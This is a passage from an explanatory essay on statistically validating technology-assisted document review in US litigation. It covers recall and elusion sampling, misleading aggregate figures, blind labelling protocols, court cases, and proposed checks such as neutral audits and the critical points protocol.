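Whatever rule ends the review, reviewers can estimate how many responsive documents they missed by randomly sampling the null set, the documents they rejected or never reached. Suppose they have found 80,000 responsive documents and the null set contains 900,000 documents. They read a random sample of 1,500 from the null set and find 30 that are responsive.

Elusion is 30 in 1,500, or 2%. Applied to the whole null set, this means about 18,000 missed documents. The total number of responsive documents is then about 98,000, and recall is 80,000 divided by 98,000, or about 82%. In general:

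recall = documents found / (documents found + elusion × size of the null set)

A different sample of 1,500 documents might have contained 24 or 37 responsive ones. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. Here the interval for elusion is about 1.35% to 2.84%, or 12,000 to 26,000 missed documents. Recall is therefore between roughly 76% and 87%.

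A party that had promised 75% recall could be comfortable with this result. One that had promised 80% could truthfully report an estimate of 82%, although the sample is also quite compatible with 77%. To narrow the interval to about 79–84%, it would need to read 6,000 documents instead of 1,500, because halving the width takes about four times as many.

The calculation treats the 80,000 as a known number, which is fair if people read and confirmed each document. If the software selected them and nobody checked, the party also has to estimate how many are responsive. Each of the 30 documents in the sample represents 600 in the null set, so relabeling a few borderline documents can noticeably change the result.

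Recall estimates are uncertain mainly because samples contain few responsive documents. In the opioid case study that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed, the expert read 1,000 documents but found only 73 responsive ones, so every recall figure depended on those 73. Relativity aiR's reported recall was 87.7%, with a confidence interval of 77.9% to 94.2%, and the trained classifier's was 64.4%, with an interval of 52.3% to 75.3%.

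### Low elusion with poor recall

Suppose a review finds 4,000 responsive documents and misses another 6,000 among the 950,000 it rejects. Elusion is 0.6%, less than a third of the 2% in the previous example, and a lawyer could tell a judge that more than 99% of the rejected documents were irrelevant. But recall is only 40%, because the review found 4,000 of the 10,000 responsive documents.

Elusion is low here mainly because only about 1% of the collection was responsive. If the reviewers had rejected every document unread, elusion would still have been about 1%, so an elusion figure means little until it is compared with prevalence.

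A sample of 1,500 also gives a much less precise estimate of recall in this case. It would contain about nine responsive documents, and the 95% interval would be roughly 27% to 61%. A party with few responsive documents needs a larger sample to reach the same precision, even though its review may be smaller.

### Documents too rare for a random sample

Recall measures the share of relevant documents found, regardless of their importance, so a review can miss a few decisive ones without visibly changing the figure. Suppose 21 emails, the number that first surfaced in the Qualcomm case, are hidden among a million rejected documents. A random sample of 3,000, twice the size of the one above, has about a 6% chance of containing any of them.

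To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the party would have to sample about 133,000 documents. A common approximation, which assumes the same document can be drawn twice, gives 143,000. Reading the sample at 25 documents an hour would take more than 5,000 hours. The reader would also have to recognise the email on sight, since the sample might well contain no other like it.

If a sample of 3,000 documents from the million contains nothing responsive, the party can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1,000 responsive documents remain. This is useful evidence that the review did not fail on a large scale, but almost no evidence about whether it missed 21 emails.

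Choosing where to sample helps far more than drawing a bigger random sample. If all 21 emails were in a group of 20,000 documents from a few engineers' mailboxes, a random sample of 3,000 documents from that group would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. But someone would first have to suspect those engineers. It makes sense to let the requesting party name some of the groups because it has more reason to look, even though the producing party is in the best position to know which mailboxes matter.

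Guha and colleagues simulated a small review with one such document left to find. They hid two documents about the JVT, the standards group in the Qualcomm case, among 1,329 irrelevant ones. The irrelevant documents were emails from a Linux mailing list and online questions about H.264, the standard the group wrote, so they somewhat resembled the relevant ones. The seed was an email chain sent to the JVT's experts, and the software had to find the notes of a JVT meeting. It used simple active learning, with one new label in each round. It confidently classified the notes as irrelevant for about 400 rounds before finding them.

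Guha and colleagues call the experiment illustrative. They used a very simple model on a tiny collection and report a single run, so we can't use the number 400 to predict how long a commercial product would take. The software was not much help, since a person reading the documents in random order would have had about a 30% chance of reaching the notes by then. The simulation is more useful as a warning about stopping rules. After hundreds of irrelevant documents in a row, almost any reviewer watching the yield would conclude that nothing was left, even though half of the relevant documents were still missing.

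### Whether the missed documents contain anything new

Missed documents would matter little if they only repeated information already in the production. Herbert Roitblat, a longtime electronic discovery researcher, argues in *FOMO* (2020) that lawyers need the information in documents, not every document that contains it. Several emails may report the same fact, and one of them may be enough. If the production contains 80% of the responsive documents, the other 20% may well add nothing.

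In Roitblat's example, a review has found 100,000 responsive documents at 80% recall, so it has missed 25,000. A topic that appears in one of every 33,381 responsive documents has a 5% chance of being absent from the 100,000 found and about a 53% chance of appearing in the 25,000 missed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2.63%, and Roitblat concludes that the missed documents would contain a new topic in at most about that share of cases.

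The figure is not really a maximum, because a topic that common would appear in about four responsive documents in total, and rarer topics are at greater risk. At 80% recall, a review that misses documents at random has a 20% chance of missing a fact recorded in only one document. The calculation also covers only one topic at a time. If a case had ten such facts, each in a different document, the chance of missing at least one would be 89%.

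Roitblat also tested the idea on real text, using 1,676 short prejudiced statements from social media as the relevant documents. Software sorted them into 100 topics by their wording. A classifier then found 81% of the statements, and these covered all 100 topics. He repeated the test with a simulation of CAL to check whether reading the top-ranked documents first would neglect some topics, and again found all 100 at about 81% recall.

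This is decent evidence that an honest review covers the common topics. But even the rarest topic contained about four statements, so the test could not show what happens to a fact that appears only once. The first classifier also trained on a random three-quarters of the relevant statements, so its training data included examples of nearly every topic. Both tests used the original researchers' labels, so they did not show the effect of mistakes by tired or partisan reviewers.

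His second test used almost 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 categories. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through each time to see every category. In 95% of the shuffles, 18.4% of the pages were enough. But no classifier chose these pages, so the test shows how quickly a random selection covers broad categories, and even the rarest had about 17 pages.

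Both the calculation and the web-page test assume that the missed documents are a random selection of the responsive ones. But a classifier tends to miss documents that resemble each other, such as short emails full of abbreviations, and a narrow reading of the request can exclude a whole subject. The assumption is least likely to hold for the omissions that the requesting party has most reason to worry about.

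Roitblat considers the objection that the production might contain a topic but lack the best evidence of it. He replies that highly probative documents can count as a topic of their own, and that nothing makes them systematically harder to find. This seems too optimistic, because people who know they are doing something wrong often write briefly and avoid the obvious words, and the producing party has more reason to reject a damaging document than a dull one. He adds that documents which are hard to find would probably be missing "everywhere". Another search with the same method might miss them too, but someone who knew the case might choose a keyword that finds them.

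Roitblat's argument about the effort of further review is stronger. The missed documents are scattered among a far larger number of irrelevant ones, so finding them could take as much work as the original review. American courts must limit discovery that is unreasonably duplicative, and a party that has honestly reached 80% recall can fairly ask what another month of reading would add. Roitblat says his analysis does not replace a reasonable search in good faith.

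### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Medical researchers who combine the results of many studies have a similar problem, but a stronger argument for stopping early. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tested a stopping rule on 135 questions about whether a diagnostic test met a required level of accuracy. The software updated its estimate of the test's accuracy as each relevant study came in, and stopped when the 95% confidence interval was entirely above or below the required level. For false positives, it had found 31% of the relevant studies on average by the time it stopped, and it reached the same conclusion as the full evidence in 97% of cases. For sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the test detects, the figures were 42% and 93%.

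Medical studies of the same test all measure the same thing, so one more usually changes the average only a little. But documents in a lawsuit can differ greatly in importance. Thousands of routine patent filings could not have outweighed 21 emails that contradicted Qualcomm's account of its role in the JVT.

Patent searches are closer to that situation, because one earlier document that describes the invention is enough to defeat an application. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) describes a rule in which the searcher multiplies the chance that the next document will be decisive by the value of knowing the right answer, and stops when the result is less than the cost of reading the document. In one test, searchers using the simplest version of this rule would read 3.4 documents on average and reach the right decision in 89% of cases,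 while those using Lewis and colleagues' rule would read 2,148 and be right every time. Fletcher and Stevenson still preferred the short search because, at the prices they had set, the extra reading cost more than the mistakes.

The longer search could have been the better choice if mistakes had been weighted more heavily. In discovery, the two sides would weight them very differently. A decisive email may be worth millions to the requesting party, while the producing party would rather never find it. A rule that weighs the searcher's own costs and benefits makes sense for a patent examiner, or for a company that wants to know what its own files contain. But if a producing party used the rule to decide how long to look for evidence that helps its opponent, the rule would favor not searching at all.

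## Validation figures that mislead

A producing party can calculate recall correctly, from a proper random sample, and still mislead others about its search. Suppose a company's files contain 800 responsive formal reports and 200 responsive emails, and the review finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 750 in 1,000, or 75%, a level at which many lawyers would stop. But recall is 87.5% for the reports and only 25% for the emails. The emails are more likely to contain what people left out of the reports.

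Overall recall is an average weighted by the number of relevant documents of each kind. If the review had found no emails, recall would still have been 70%. A party that wanted to withhold its emails could therefore meet a common recall target by reviewing everything else well.

### Epic v. Apple

In 2020 the games company Epic sued Apple over the rules of its App Store. By December Apple had produced about 3.8 million documents, and the two sides were arguing about how to validate the search. Guha and colleagues quote a joint letter to the court in which Epic complained that 2.2 million of the documents were versions of a single automatic email. A service called iTunes Content Manager appeared to send it whenever iTunes content changed. Epic argued that the emails were worthless as evidence even if they were technically responsive.

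Epic worried that Apple would pass almost any recall test if these emails counted. It wrote that, on reasonable assumptions, overall recall could exceed 75% while recall for everything else was only 57%. The same result follows if every document Apple produced was responsive, and Apple found all the automatic emails but missed 1.2 million other documents.

| | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
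| Automatic emails | 2.2 million | 0 | 100% |
| Everything else | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| Total | 3.8 million | 1.2 million | 76% |

Perfect recall for the automatic emails is plausible, because a classifier trained on a few of them will identify the rest. Removing exact duplicates would not eliminate these emails if each described a different change.

These were the plaintiffs' claims. The 57% illustrated what could happen, but nobody had measured Apple's recall, and no judge ruled on the argument. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson heard both sides on 9 December and told them to negotiate. Six days later he signed a protocol they had agreed on. The iTunes emails made up 58% of the production, and according to Guha and colleagues, the protocol excluded from validation any document that made up more than 2% of the dataset.

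A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it catches only the largest groups. If the dataset were the 3.8 million documents produced, a 2% threshold would be 76,000 documents. Thirty different automatic notices with 60,000 copies each would all stay in, and together they would make up 47% of the documents. It would be safer to treat all automatic mail as one group and leave it out.

### Domestic Airline Travel

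The worry in the Apple dispute was what a correct figure would conceal, but in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the United States District Court for the District of Columbia dealt with incorrect figures. Passengers had accused the largest American airlines of conspiring to restrain competition, and Delta and United were still defending the case. United had agreed with the plaintiffs that its TAR process would reach an estimated recall of at least 75%, and that it would aim higher if it could do so with "a reasonable level of precision".

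On 27 April 2018, one business day before the production deadline, United reported estimates of 85% recall and 58% precision from its control set, the random documents against which it had tested the software. The protocol also required United to hand over raw counts from a separate validation sample. These gave the numbers of responsive documents the software had selected and missed, and the number of irrelevant documents it had selected. The plaintiffs calculated from these counts that recall was 97.4% and precision only 16.7%.

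The lawyers exchanged emails about the discrepancy until late July, when United said that it had reported the control-set figures incorrectly and that the correct ones matched the validation sample. Kollar-Kotelly does not explain how the mistake happened.

United had delivered more than 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were responsive. If the original figures had been right, it would have produced about 880,000 documents from the same files, consisting of 85% of the responsive ones and some 370,000 irrelevant ones. Instead the plaintiffs received about 2.9 million irrelevant documents. At 25 documents an hour, each of the 70 lawyers reading for them would need about 1,660 hours, most of a working year, to get through the irrelevant ones alone. Delta's analysis, which the plaintiffs called "preposterous", assumed a rate of three documents a minute, which would reduce this to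 about 230 hours.

The plaintiffs considered using their own TAR software to filter out the millions of unresponsive documents, but concluded that it was unlikely to work. They asked for six more months. United replied that the plaintiffs had always cared more about recall than precision, had approved the 85% recall figure without asking about precision, and "got what they bargained for". Judge Kollar-Kotelly cited the protocol's reference to reasonable precision and granted the extension. She called the cause a "glitch" and did not decide whether 16.7% precision was reasonable or whether United had deliberately buried the plaintiffs in documents.

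United's figures fit a cut-off set far too low, followed by a mistaken report, better than they fit overly broad labelling. Guha and colleagues compare the case to the use of such labels to hide important documents. But if United's reviewers had labelled that broadly, they would have marked most of the selected documents in the validation sample as responsive, and measured precision would have been high.

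Any party can raise recall by lowering the cut-off and sending more documents, so a recall of 97.4% does not by itself show that a review went well. The plaintiffs found the problem because they had negotiated for the counts as well as the percentages and could do the division themselves. They still had to trust the labels used to produce the counts.

### Who labels the validation sample

The producing party's lawyers usually label the validation sample. A lawyer who knows that a document comes from the null set also knows that marking it responsive will lower recall and may force her client to resume the review. Marking it responsive raises recall if she knows it comes from the documents already selected.

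The protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case against chicken producers, addresses this by not telling the person who labels the sample where each document came from. The party combines three kinds of documents in the sample: those the review found, those reviewers rejected and those nobody read. Guha and colleagues report a sample of 3,000 documents, and their collection includes similar protocols from later cases brought by peanut farmers and by home sellers.

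Lawyers for both sides of an antitrust suit against the healthcare company Zelis and several large insurers adopted the same design in an agreement attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026), which asked the court to approve the agreement. The producing party draws random samples of 400 documents found responsive, 400 that a person rejected, and 1,200 that the software kept out of human review. A lawyer familiar with the case labels all 2,000 without seeing which group each came from or how it was labeled before. The party then scales each sample's results up to the size of its group and estimates recall, counting as missed both the responsive documents that people rejected and those that nobody read.

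The documents that reviewers read and rejected matter because reviewers miss many relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack cite one study in which estimates of human reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80%. A party that sampled only the unread documents would count none of those mistakes.

The next table applies the Zelis method to an invented collection of a million documents. The last column assumes that a lawyer who knows the source of each document has rejected half of the responsive documents that the review missed.

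| | Documents | Sampled | Responsive, fair labels | Responsive, partisan labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the review | 100,000 | 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Rejected by a person | 200,000 | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| Never read | 700,000 | 1,200 | 48 | 24 |
| Estimated recall | | | 65% | 79% |

With fair labels, the review found about 90,000 responsive documents, wrongly rejected 20,000 and left 28,000 unread, so recall is 90,000 out of 138,000, or about 65%. The partisan lawyer changed 44 of 2,000 labels and raised the estimate by 14 percentage points. Changing only 17 labels among the unread documents would have raised it past 70%, the minimum in the Zelis agreement. Competent reviewers disagree often enough that she could probably defend each of those changes.

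Blinding removes most of this advantage. A lawyer who cannot see the source might still be strict and reject half of the responsive documents in each of the three groups. The estimate for documents found would then fall to 45,000 and the estimate for those missed to 24,000, so recall would stay at 65%.

### What blinding does not cure

That result holds only if her strictness affects all three groups equally. Suppose the request is for documents about overheating batteries, and the producing party's lawyers decided from the start that it doesn't cover complaints about smoke. The review will have rejected those complaints or left them unread, so almost none will be among the documents found. If they make up half of what the review missed, a blind reviewer who shares the lawyers' reading will reject the same 44 documents as the partisan reviewer. Recall will again be 79%, even though she acted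 in good faith and did not know where any document came from.

The Zelis agreement expressly allows the blind reviewer to be a lawyer who took part in the original review. Such a lawyer may recognise some of the documents and will very likely interpret the request the same way again.

A blinded reviewer still works for the producing party, even when a damaging email appears in the sample. Under the agreement, her client must identify to its opponent every sample document the review missed that she marks responsive. Marking the email irrelevant keeps it hidden if the review missed it, and lowers estimated recall by less than a tenth of a point if the review had already found it. Blinding therefore protects the recall figure much better than it protects any single document.

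The requesting party can't easily notice either problem, because the agreement gives it only the missed documents that the blind reviewer marked responsive. To check her labels, someone else would have to look at the documents she marked irrelevant.

The agreement requires the parties to consider both recall and whether the missed documents are new and important or repeat what the production already contains. This is sensible, since one decisive email among the 44 could matter more than the difference between 65% and 79%. But a review that reaches 70% is presumed valid, so the requesting party would have to argue against that presumption from the few dozen missed documents it has seen. A review that falls short must continue and be tested on another sample, which brings back the upward bias of testing until the review passes.

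### Separate figures for each request or document type

Separate recall figures would have revealed the missing emails in the opening example and, on Epic's assumptions, Apple's 57%. Guha and colleagues suggest that requesting parties ask for recall on each request. If nobody knows the important groups in advance, software could sort the documents into clusters of similar documents, and the producing party could report recall for each cluster. Recall of 76% in one cluster and 35% in another would show that the review had neglected the second.

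The producing party could protect confidential subjects by numbering the clusters without describing them. But the requesting party would then not know whether the neglected cluster contained safety complaints or canteen menus, and could use the low figure mainly as a reason to ask for more information.

The main objection is the time sampling takes. If 1% of a collection is responsive, the parties need to label about 10,000 random documents to get a sample with 100 responsive ones, which takes 400 hours at 25 documents an hour. If the review found 70 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 60% to 79%.

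If the responsive documents are spread evenly over ten requests, the same sample contains about ten for each. If the review found seven of the ten for one request, recall for that request could be from 35% to 93%. To get 100 responsive documents for every request, people would have to label about 100,000 documents, which would take 4,000 hours. Requests rarely have equal numbers of responsive documents, and those with fewer would need even larger samples.

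But a party does not need that much precision to spot a serious failure. In the opening example, a sample with 100 responsive documents would contain about 80 reports and 20 emails. If the review had found only five of the 20 emails, the confidence interval for email recall would run from about 9% to 49%. That range is wide, but even 49% would be a poor result. Breaking down the existing sample this way costs almost nothing, and the parties could then pay for a larger sample only for groups where recall looks low.

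Some groups will appear to have low recall by chance. If true recall were 75% for all ten requests and the sample contained ten responsive documents for each, there would be about a 56% chance that at least one request would appear to have recall of 50% or less. A requesting party that treated every low figure as proof of a bad search would often be wrong, and a producing party could fairly resist an order to redo its review on that basis. A second sample from the suspicious group would usually show whether its recall is actually low.

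Breakdowns by document type are easier to follow up than breakdowns by request. The party already knows which files are emails, so it can draw a sample from the emails alone. It doesn't know which unread documents answer a particular request until somebody reads them, though search terms can narrow the field. The protocol in a case about the blood-pressure drug valsartan partly follows this approach. According to Guha and colleagues, it draws 5,000 documents from at least six specifically defined groups, using criteria that include whether a person has reviewed a document and whether it matches a search query.

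The parties should choose the groups before they see any results, because a producing party that chose them afterwards could hide each weak spot in a larger group.

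## Checking the other side's review

Validation figures depend on labels, which the producing party's own lawyers usually assign. This is true even when they label blind. Someone else can check the labels, but this costs money and often means showing an opponent documents it has no right to see. Such checks would be hard to justify if the threat of punishment already kept producing parties honest.

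### Whether sanctions are enough

American courts can punish both dishonesty and carelessness in discovery. Under Rule 37, they can impose severe penalties on a party that destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent. Guha and colleagues cite one party that installed a program to find and delete particular files, and another that altered a photograph and deleted videos. Under Rule 26(g), courts have also sanctioned lawyers who failed to supervise a search, or who overlooked a database they should have known about, even if the mistake was honest.

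The American Bar Association's model rules also forbid lawyers to conceal evidence unlawfully and require them to make a reasonably diligent effort to comply with a proper discovery request. More than 38 states expect lawyers to keep up with relevant technology. A lawyer who rigged a review would break the rule against concealment, and one who ran the software without understanding it might not meet the standard of competence.

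Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of TAR is possible but "narrower than expected". Some of the tricks they describe are already punishable. An engineer who copied harmless emails to drown out the ones about the JVT would have to know what he was doing or be grossly negligent, and a court could infer intent. Other tricks would probably only partly work, because later rounds of training may correct the software's errors or a witness may reveal what the search missed, as happened to Qualcomm. The requesting party can also protect itself by negotiating a good protocol.

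Deterrence works best against acts that leave traces, such as altering a file. It is much less effective against a party that stops its review early, combines a dangerous request with a harmless one, or reports only overall recall. Guha and colleagues call this gamesmanship, meaning sharp practice that often goes unpunished under the rules, and they expect most abuse of TAR to take this form.

The Qualcomm case is also less reassuring than it looks, because Broadcom learned of the emails in the middle of a trial, and nobody can count the cases in which the other side never asked the right question. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* had not negotiated the protocol terms they needed and could not get them from the judge later. Guha and colleagues themselves warn that abuse becomes "highly dangerous and maybe even likely" where deterrence, later discovery or the opponent's defences are missing.

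Other scholars are more worried. David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach fear that automated discovery could lead to more abuse than manual review and be harder to oversee, with opposing technical experts taking over from lawyers. Seth Endo argues that opaque software makes it harder for litigants to take part in their own case, and Dana Remus points out that lawyers who train software can be as aggressive as before. Guha and colleagues share some of these concerns, warning that a mistake in a model applied to millions of documents spreads further than any single reviewer's, that the model's statistics may give judges a false sense of security, and that a changed setting is harder to notice than a deleted email.

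Companies that are often sued have a further advantage, because they can keep the labelled documents from past cases and test different software on them. A company might learn that one setting works well on long documents but misses short chat messages, then choose that setting in a case where the chat messages are damaging. Its opponent would struggle to show this weakness, because public test collections are small and contain few newer kinds of document. Guha and colleagues suggest asking the company to compare its settings with those it used in earlier cases. They think the imbalance is manageable, because plaintiffs in the largest cases often have well-funded lawyers, and others can copy an existing protocol cheaply if the other side agrees.

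Even when a failure comes to light, it may be unclear whether it was deliberate. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a case brought by a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf. The defendants had admitted some errors in their productions but called them minimal. They then learned that they had overlooked more than 45,000 documents, partly because of a typo in the search terms. The typo was probably an accident, but a deliberate misspelling would have looked the same.

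Nobody has good figures on how often producing parties manipulate TAR, and Guha and colleagues consider it too early to say whether new sanctions are needed. No court found deliberate manipulation in the TAR disputes described so far, but that is weak evidence that producing parties are honest. A practical advantage of a check that finds missing documents is that nobody needs to prove why they were missing.

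### What each check can find

Suppose a review has rejected 900,000 documents, of which 18,000 are responsive. Half of these are complaints about smoke, which the producing party's lawyers wrongly think fall outside a request about overheating batteries. A random sample of 3,000 rejected documents would contain about 60 responsive ones, including about 30 of the smoke complaints.

The next table compares five ways to check this review. It assumes that outsiders interpret the request correctly, that someone has removed privileged documents, and that people read 25 documents an hour.

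| Check | Missed documents found | Irrelevant documents the requesting party sees | Time spent reading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads a description of the process | 0 | 0 | None |
| Producing party labels the sample | 30 | 0 | 120 hours |
| Neutral expert labels the sample | 60 | 0 | 120 hours |
| Requesting party labels the sample | 60 | 2,940 | 120 hours |
| Requesting party labels everything | 18,000 | 882,000 | 36,000 hours |

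The estimate of elusion is 1% or 2%, depending on who labels the documents. The choice of labeller also determines whether the requesting party receives any of the smoke complaints. Thirty examples would be enough to show a judge that the producing party had misread the request, and to retrain the software.

### Samples of the null set

A court can order a sample of the null set without waiting for evidence of a fault. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a prescription drug dispute with antitrust and racketeering claims, the two sides had agreed to search with keywords but disagreed about what should happen after the production. The defendants proposed to discuss further search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed certain categories of documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set.

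Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston adopted the plaintiffs' proposal. According to eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Court Sides with Plaintiff’s Proposal, Orders Random Sample of the Null Set*, the sampling would take place after the production, and the defendants would have to hand over any responsive documents found. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) treats this sampling as part of the reasonable inquiry that lawyers must make in any case. The ruling is therefore relevant to TAR even though the parties were using keywords.

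Under the defendants' version, the plaintiffs would have had to suspect a gap before anyone looked for one. Judge Beeler's rule in *Schulte* eight years later was close to the proposal Johnston turned down. The rulings differ partly because Johnston was settling a protocol before the production, while Beeler was applying one the parties had already signed.

The *Valsartan* protocol, which a federal court in New Jersey approved in December 2020, tests a review in two stages. According to Guha and colleagues' collection of protocols, a party can't stop until it has reviewed 15% of the documents and estimated recall at 80% or more. It must also test elusion at 95% confidence with a margin of five percentage points. By the usual formula, this margin requires a sample of only about 385 documents. Even if none of them were responsive, up to 0.8% of the null set could be, or about 7,000 documents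 in a null set of 900,000.

The second stage, the validation sample of 5,000 documents, is a much better test. Reading it takes about 200 hours, which is little in a case of that size. But the protocol excludes images and badly scanned documents from TAR, and Guha and colleagues could not tell how the parties would decide which scans were too poor to include.

The protocol in a mass lawsuit over 3M's military earplugs used a smaller sample of 1,750 documents to measure elusion. It also required lawyers to read every document the software scored above 56 out of 100. Fixing this cut-off in advance prevented the producing party from choosing it later, but the party's labels still determined which documents scored above 56.

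### The Justice Department's terms

The US Department of Justice gets more access than most private plaintiffs. When its Antitrust Division investigates a merger, it can send the companies a "second request", a demand for more documents. Companies that want to use TAR to answer it must follow the division's terms, and approval of the merger may depend on whether they do.

The division's model agreement bars a company from culling its files with search terms or manual review before it applies the software. The company must exclude non-text documents from the TAR process and train the software separately for foreign-language documents. Guha and colleagues add that the division's agreements let government staff review documents the company has classed as non-responsive. This review corresponds to the fourth row of the table, and it can reveal that the company read the request narrowly, because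 the government applies its own reading.

In return, the companies show a regulator documents it did not ask for. Remus notes that irrelevant documents may reveal unethical or criminal conduct, embarrass an employee, or help the other side in an unrelated dispute. A company that wants its merger approved may accept these risks. Most defendants in private lawsuits gain nothing by doing so, so a plaintiff who wants similar terms will usually need a court order.

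A 2017 Justice Department paper reported that TAR was working well for both the division and the companies in most investigations. This is the department's own assessment, and companies that need its approval have reason not to complain. The terms at least show that large companies can complete a TAR review while a government agency examines the documents they rejected.

### A judge or a neutral expert

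A producing party that objects to showing its opponent irrelevant documents can show them to a judge instead. Guha and colleagues want judges to inspect more reviews privately, partly because this could replace months of negotiation over a protocol. They quote two lawyers, Christine Payne and Michelle Six, who complain that demands for openness have "weaponized" TAR and produced expensive, cumbersome protocols.

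How useful a private inspection is depends on what the judge reads. The letters in *Winfield* could not show whether the city had interpreted the requests correctly. A judge who read 300 rejected documents could form her own view in about 12 hours. But she would know less about the case than the lawyers, and the plaintiffs could not point out a code name she had missed.

A neutral expert has more time and technical skill than a judge. Guha and colleagues suggest an independent auditor, possibly a special master, who would have access to the software and the data but could not disclose the documents. The auditor could check for problems that sampling may not reveal, such as a vocabulary setting that leaves out the name of a standards group.

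In practice, a neutral may supervise the test and leave the labelling to the parties. In a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL, for example, the companies were "bitterly divided" over whether Deal Genius had produced enough of its emails, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. The court appointed Philip Favro as special master, and he worked out an order with the parties under which Deal Genius would repeat part of its search.

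Deal Genius produced 54 documents in March 2023. Favro's later ruling, published by FindLaw, deals with the one remaining issue, the order's requirement that Deal Genius also sample the documents its search terms had not matched. The neutral could insist that the company carry out the test it had agreed to, but the company's own side would read the sample, so the arrangement is the same as in the second row of the table, except with better enforcement.

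Under a stricter arrangement, the neutral would label the sample or repeat the whole review. In the case that Exterro describes, the relator asked for a neutral vendor to redo the whole collection and review. A complete rerun may cost as much as the first review, so it makes more sense after a sample has shown a serious failure. A neutral who does the labelling needs a good briefing from both sides, because if only the producing party explains what the request means, the neutral may adopt that party's mistakes in reading it.

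### Letting the requesting party do the labelling

Some scholars would make the party requesting the documents responsible for running the search, an idea for which Guha and colleagues cite Engstrom and Gelbach. In a 2015 article, Gelbach and Bruce Kobayashi had already described two problems with the present system. The requesting party can make expensive demands because its opponent pays for most of the search, and the opponent's lawyers must work hard to help their client's adversary.

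A requesting party that did its own searching would have to spend its own time on broad requests, and it would have strong reason to search thoroughly. But its lawyers would remember the private material they read, even if a confidentiality order forbade them to use it. The producing party would first have to search for and remove privileged documents, which would give it another opportunity to hide things. The requesting party might also call marginal documents responsive to keep them.

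The requesting party could avoid reading the files by describing what it wants to a neutral, who would run the software. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022) considered a version of this in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*. They did not think a requesting party could supply a working classifier, because only its opponent has the real documents needed to train one. Language models weaken this objection because they accept instructions in ordinary words. A neutral could run the requesting party's instructions on the files and, after a check for privilege, hand over what the model selected. The requesting party would still not know its opponent's code names, so it would need a few sample documents or several attempts.

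Criminal cases present a similar conflict. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had to disclose evidence that favours the accused and could affect the outcome. If they have seized millions of files, they could use TAR to look for such evidence. But a classifier trained to find evidence of guilt might not rank evidence of an alibi highly, so they would have to train one separately to find evidence that helps the defence.

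Prosecutors may also not know which documents would help the defence, because that depends on what the defence plans to argue. The defence could give them examples or instructions, but doing so would reveal its strategy. To avoid this, a separate team that was not allowed to talk to the trial prosecutors could run the search.

### The critical points protocol

All these checks either expose many irrelevant documents or examine only a sample. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan designed a procedure that, under strict assumptions, guarantees that the requesting party receives every responsive document and as few others as possible. It works by showing the requesting party the rejected documents closest to the boundary between responsive and irrelevant.

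1. The producing party gives all its documents to a trusted third party and says which ones are responsive.
2. The third party's software checks whether a single straight boundary can separate these from the rest. If it can't, the requesting party receives everything.
3. Otherwise, the software looks for critical points. A rejected document is a critical point if it could move to the responsive side by itself and a straight boundary could still separate the two groups.
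4. The requesting party receives the supposedly responsive documents and the critical points, and labels them all.
5. A court settles any disagreement between the two sides' labels.
6. The software works out which other documents could still be responsive, given the settled labels, and the requesting party receives those too.

Suppose ten documents lie on a line, numbered 1 to 10, and 8, 9 and 10 are responsive. The boundary between responsive and irrelevant documents is a single cut, which falls between 7 and 8 if the producing party reports honestly. Document 7 is a critical point because the cut could move to between 6 and 7, which would put 7 with the responsive documents. Document 6 is not a critical point, because any cut that put it with the responsive documents would put 7 there too.

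The requesting party therefore receives documents 7, 8, 9 and 10 and agrees that 7 is irrelevant. Documents 1 to 6 are further from the responsive group than 7, so they must be irrelevant too, and the producing party doesn't have to disclose them.

Now suppose the producing party hides document 8 and reports only 9 and 10. Document 8 becomes the critical point. The requesting party receives it, says it is responsive, and wins in court. No document has been confirmed as irrelevant, so any of the remaining seven might be responsive, and the third party therefore releases all ten.

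| Documents reported as responsive | Shown first | What happens next | Total revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 (honest) | 7 to 10 | Both sides agree that 7 is irrelevant | 4 |
| 9, 10 | 8 to 10 | The court finds that 8 is responsive | 10 |
| 8, 10 | All | No single cut leaves out 9 alone | 10 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 to 10 | The court finds that 7 is irrelevant | 5 |

Honest reporting reveals the fewest documents. The paper proves this in general, and also proves that no procedure could guarantee full recall while revealing fewer. If document 7 stayed secret, the requesting party could not rule out that it was responsive.

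For a large collection, the parties would run the procedure on a sample. The requesting party would use the results to train a classifier, and the third party would apply it to all the files. With a support vector machine, the requesting party would get the same classifier as if it had seen every label in the sample, because the irrelevant documents it had not seen would not affect the boundary.

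These guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. One is that every document reaches the third party, so the procedure would not have found the emails on Raveendran's laptop if Qualcomm had never copied them. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan reply that a duty to hand over everything is easier to enforce than the present one because it involves no judgment, so a lawyer couldn't excuse a missing file by saying it had seemed irrelevant. They suggest that an email provider or the court system could act as the third party, or that cryptography might replace it.

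The procedure also assumes that a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly, which is unlikely for real documents. Finally, it relies on the courts to decide every disputed label, and there could be many disputes because the critical points are likely to be borderline documents. If an honest lawyer misjudged document 8, her client would lose the privacy of all ten documents.

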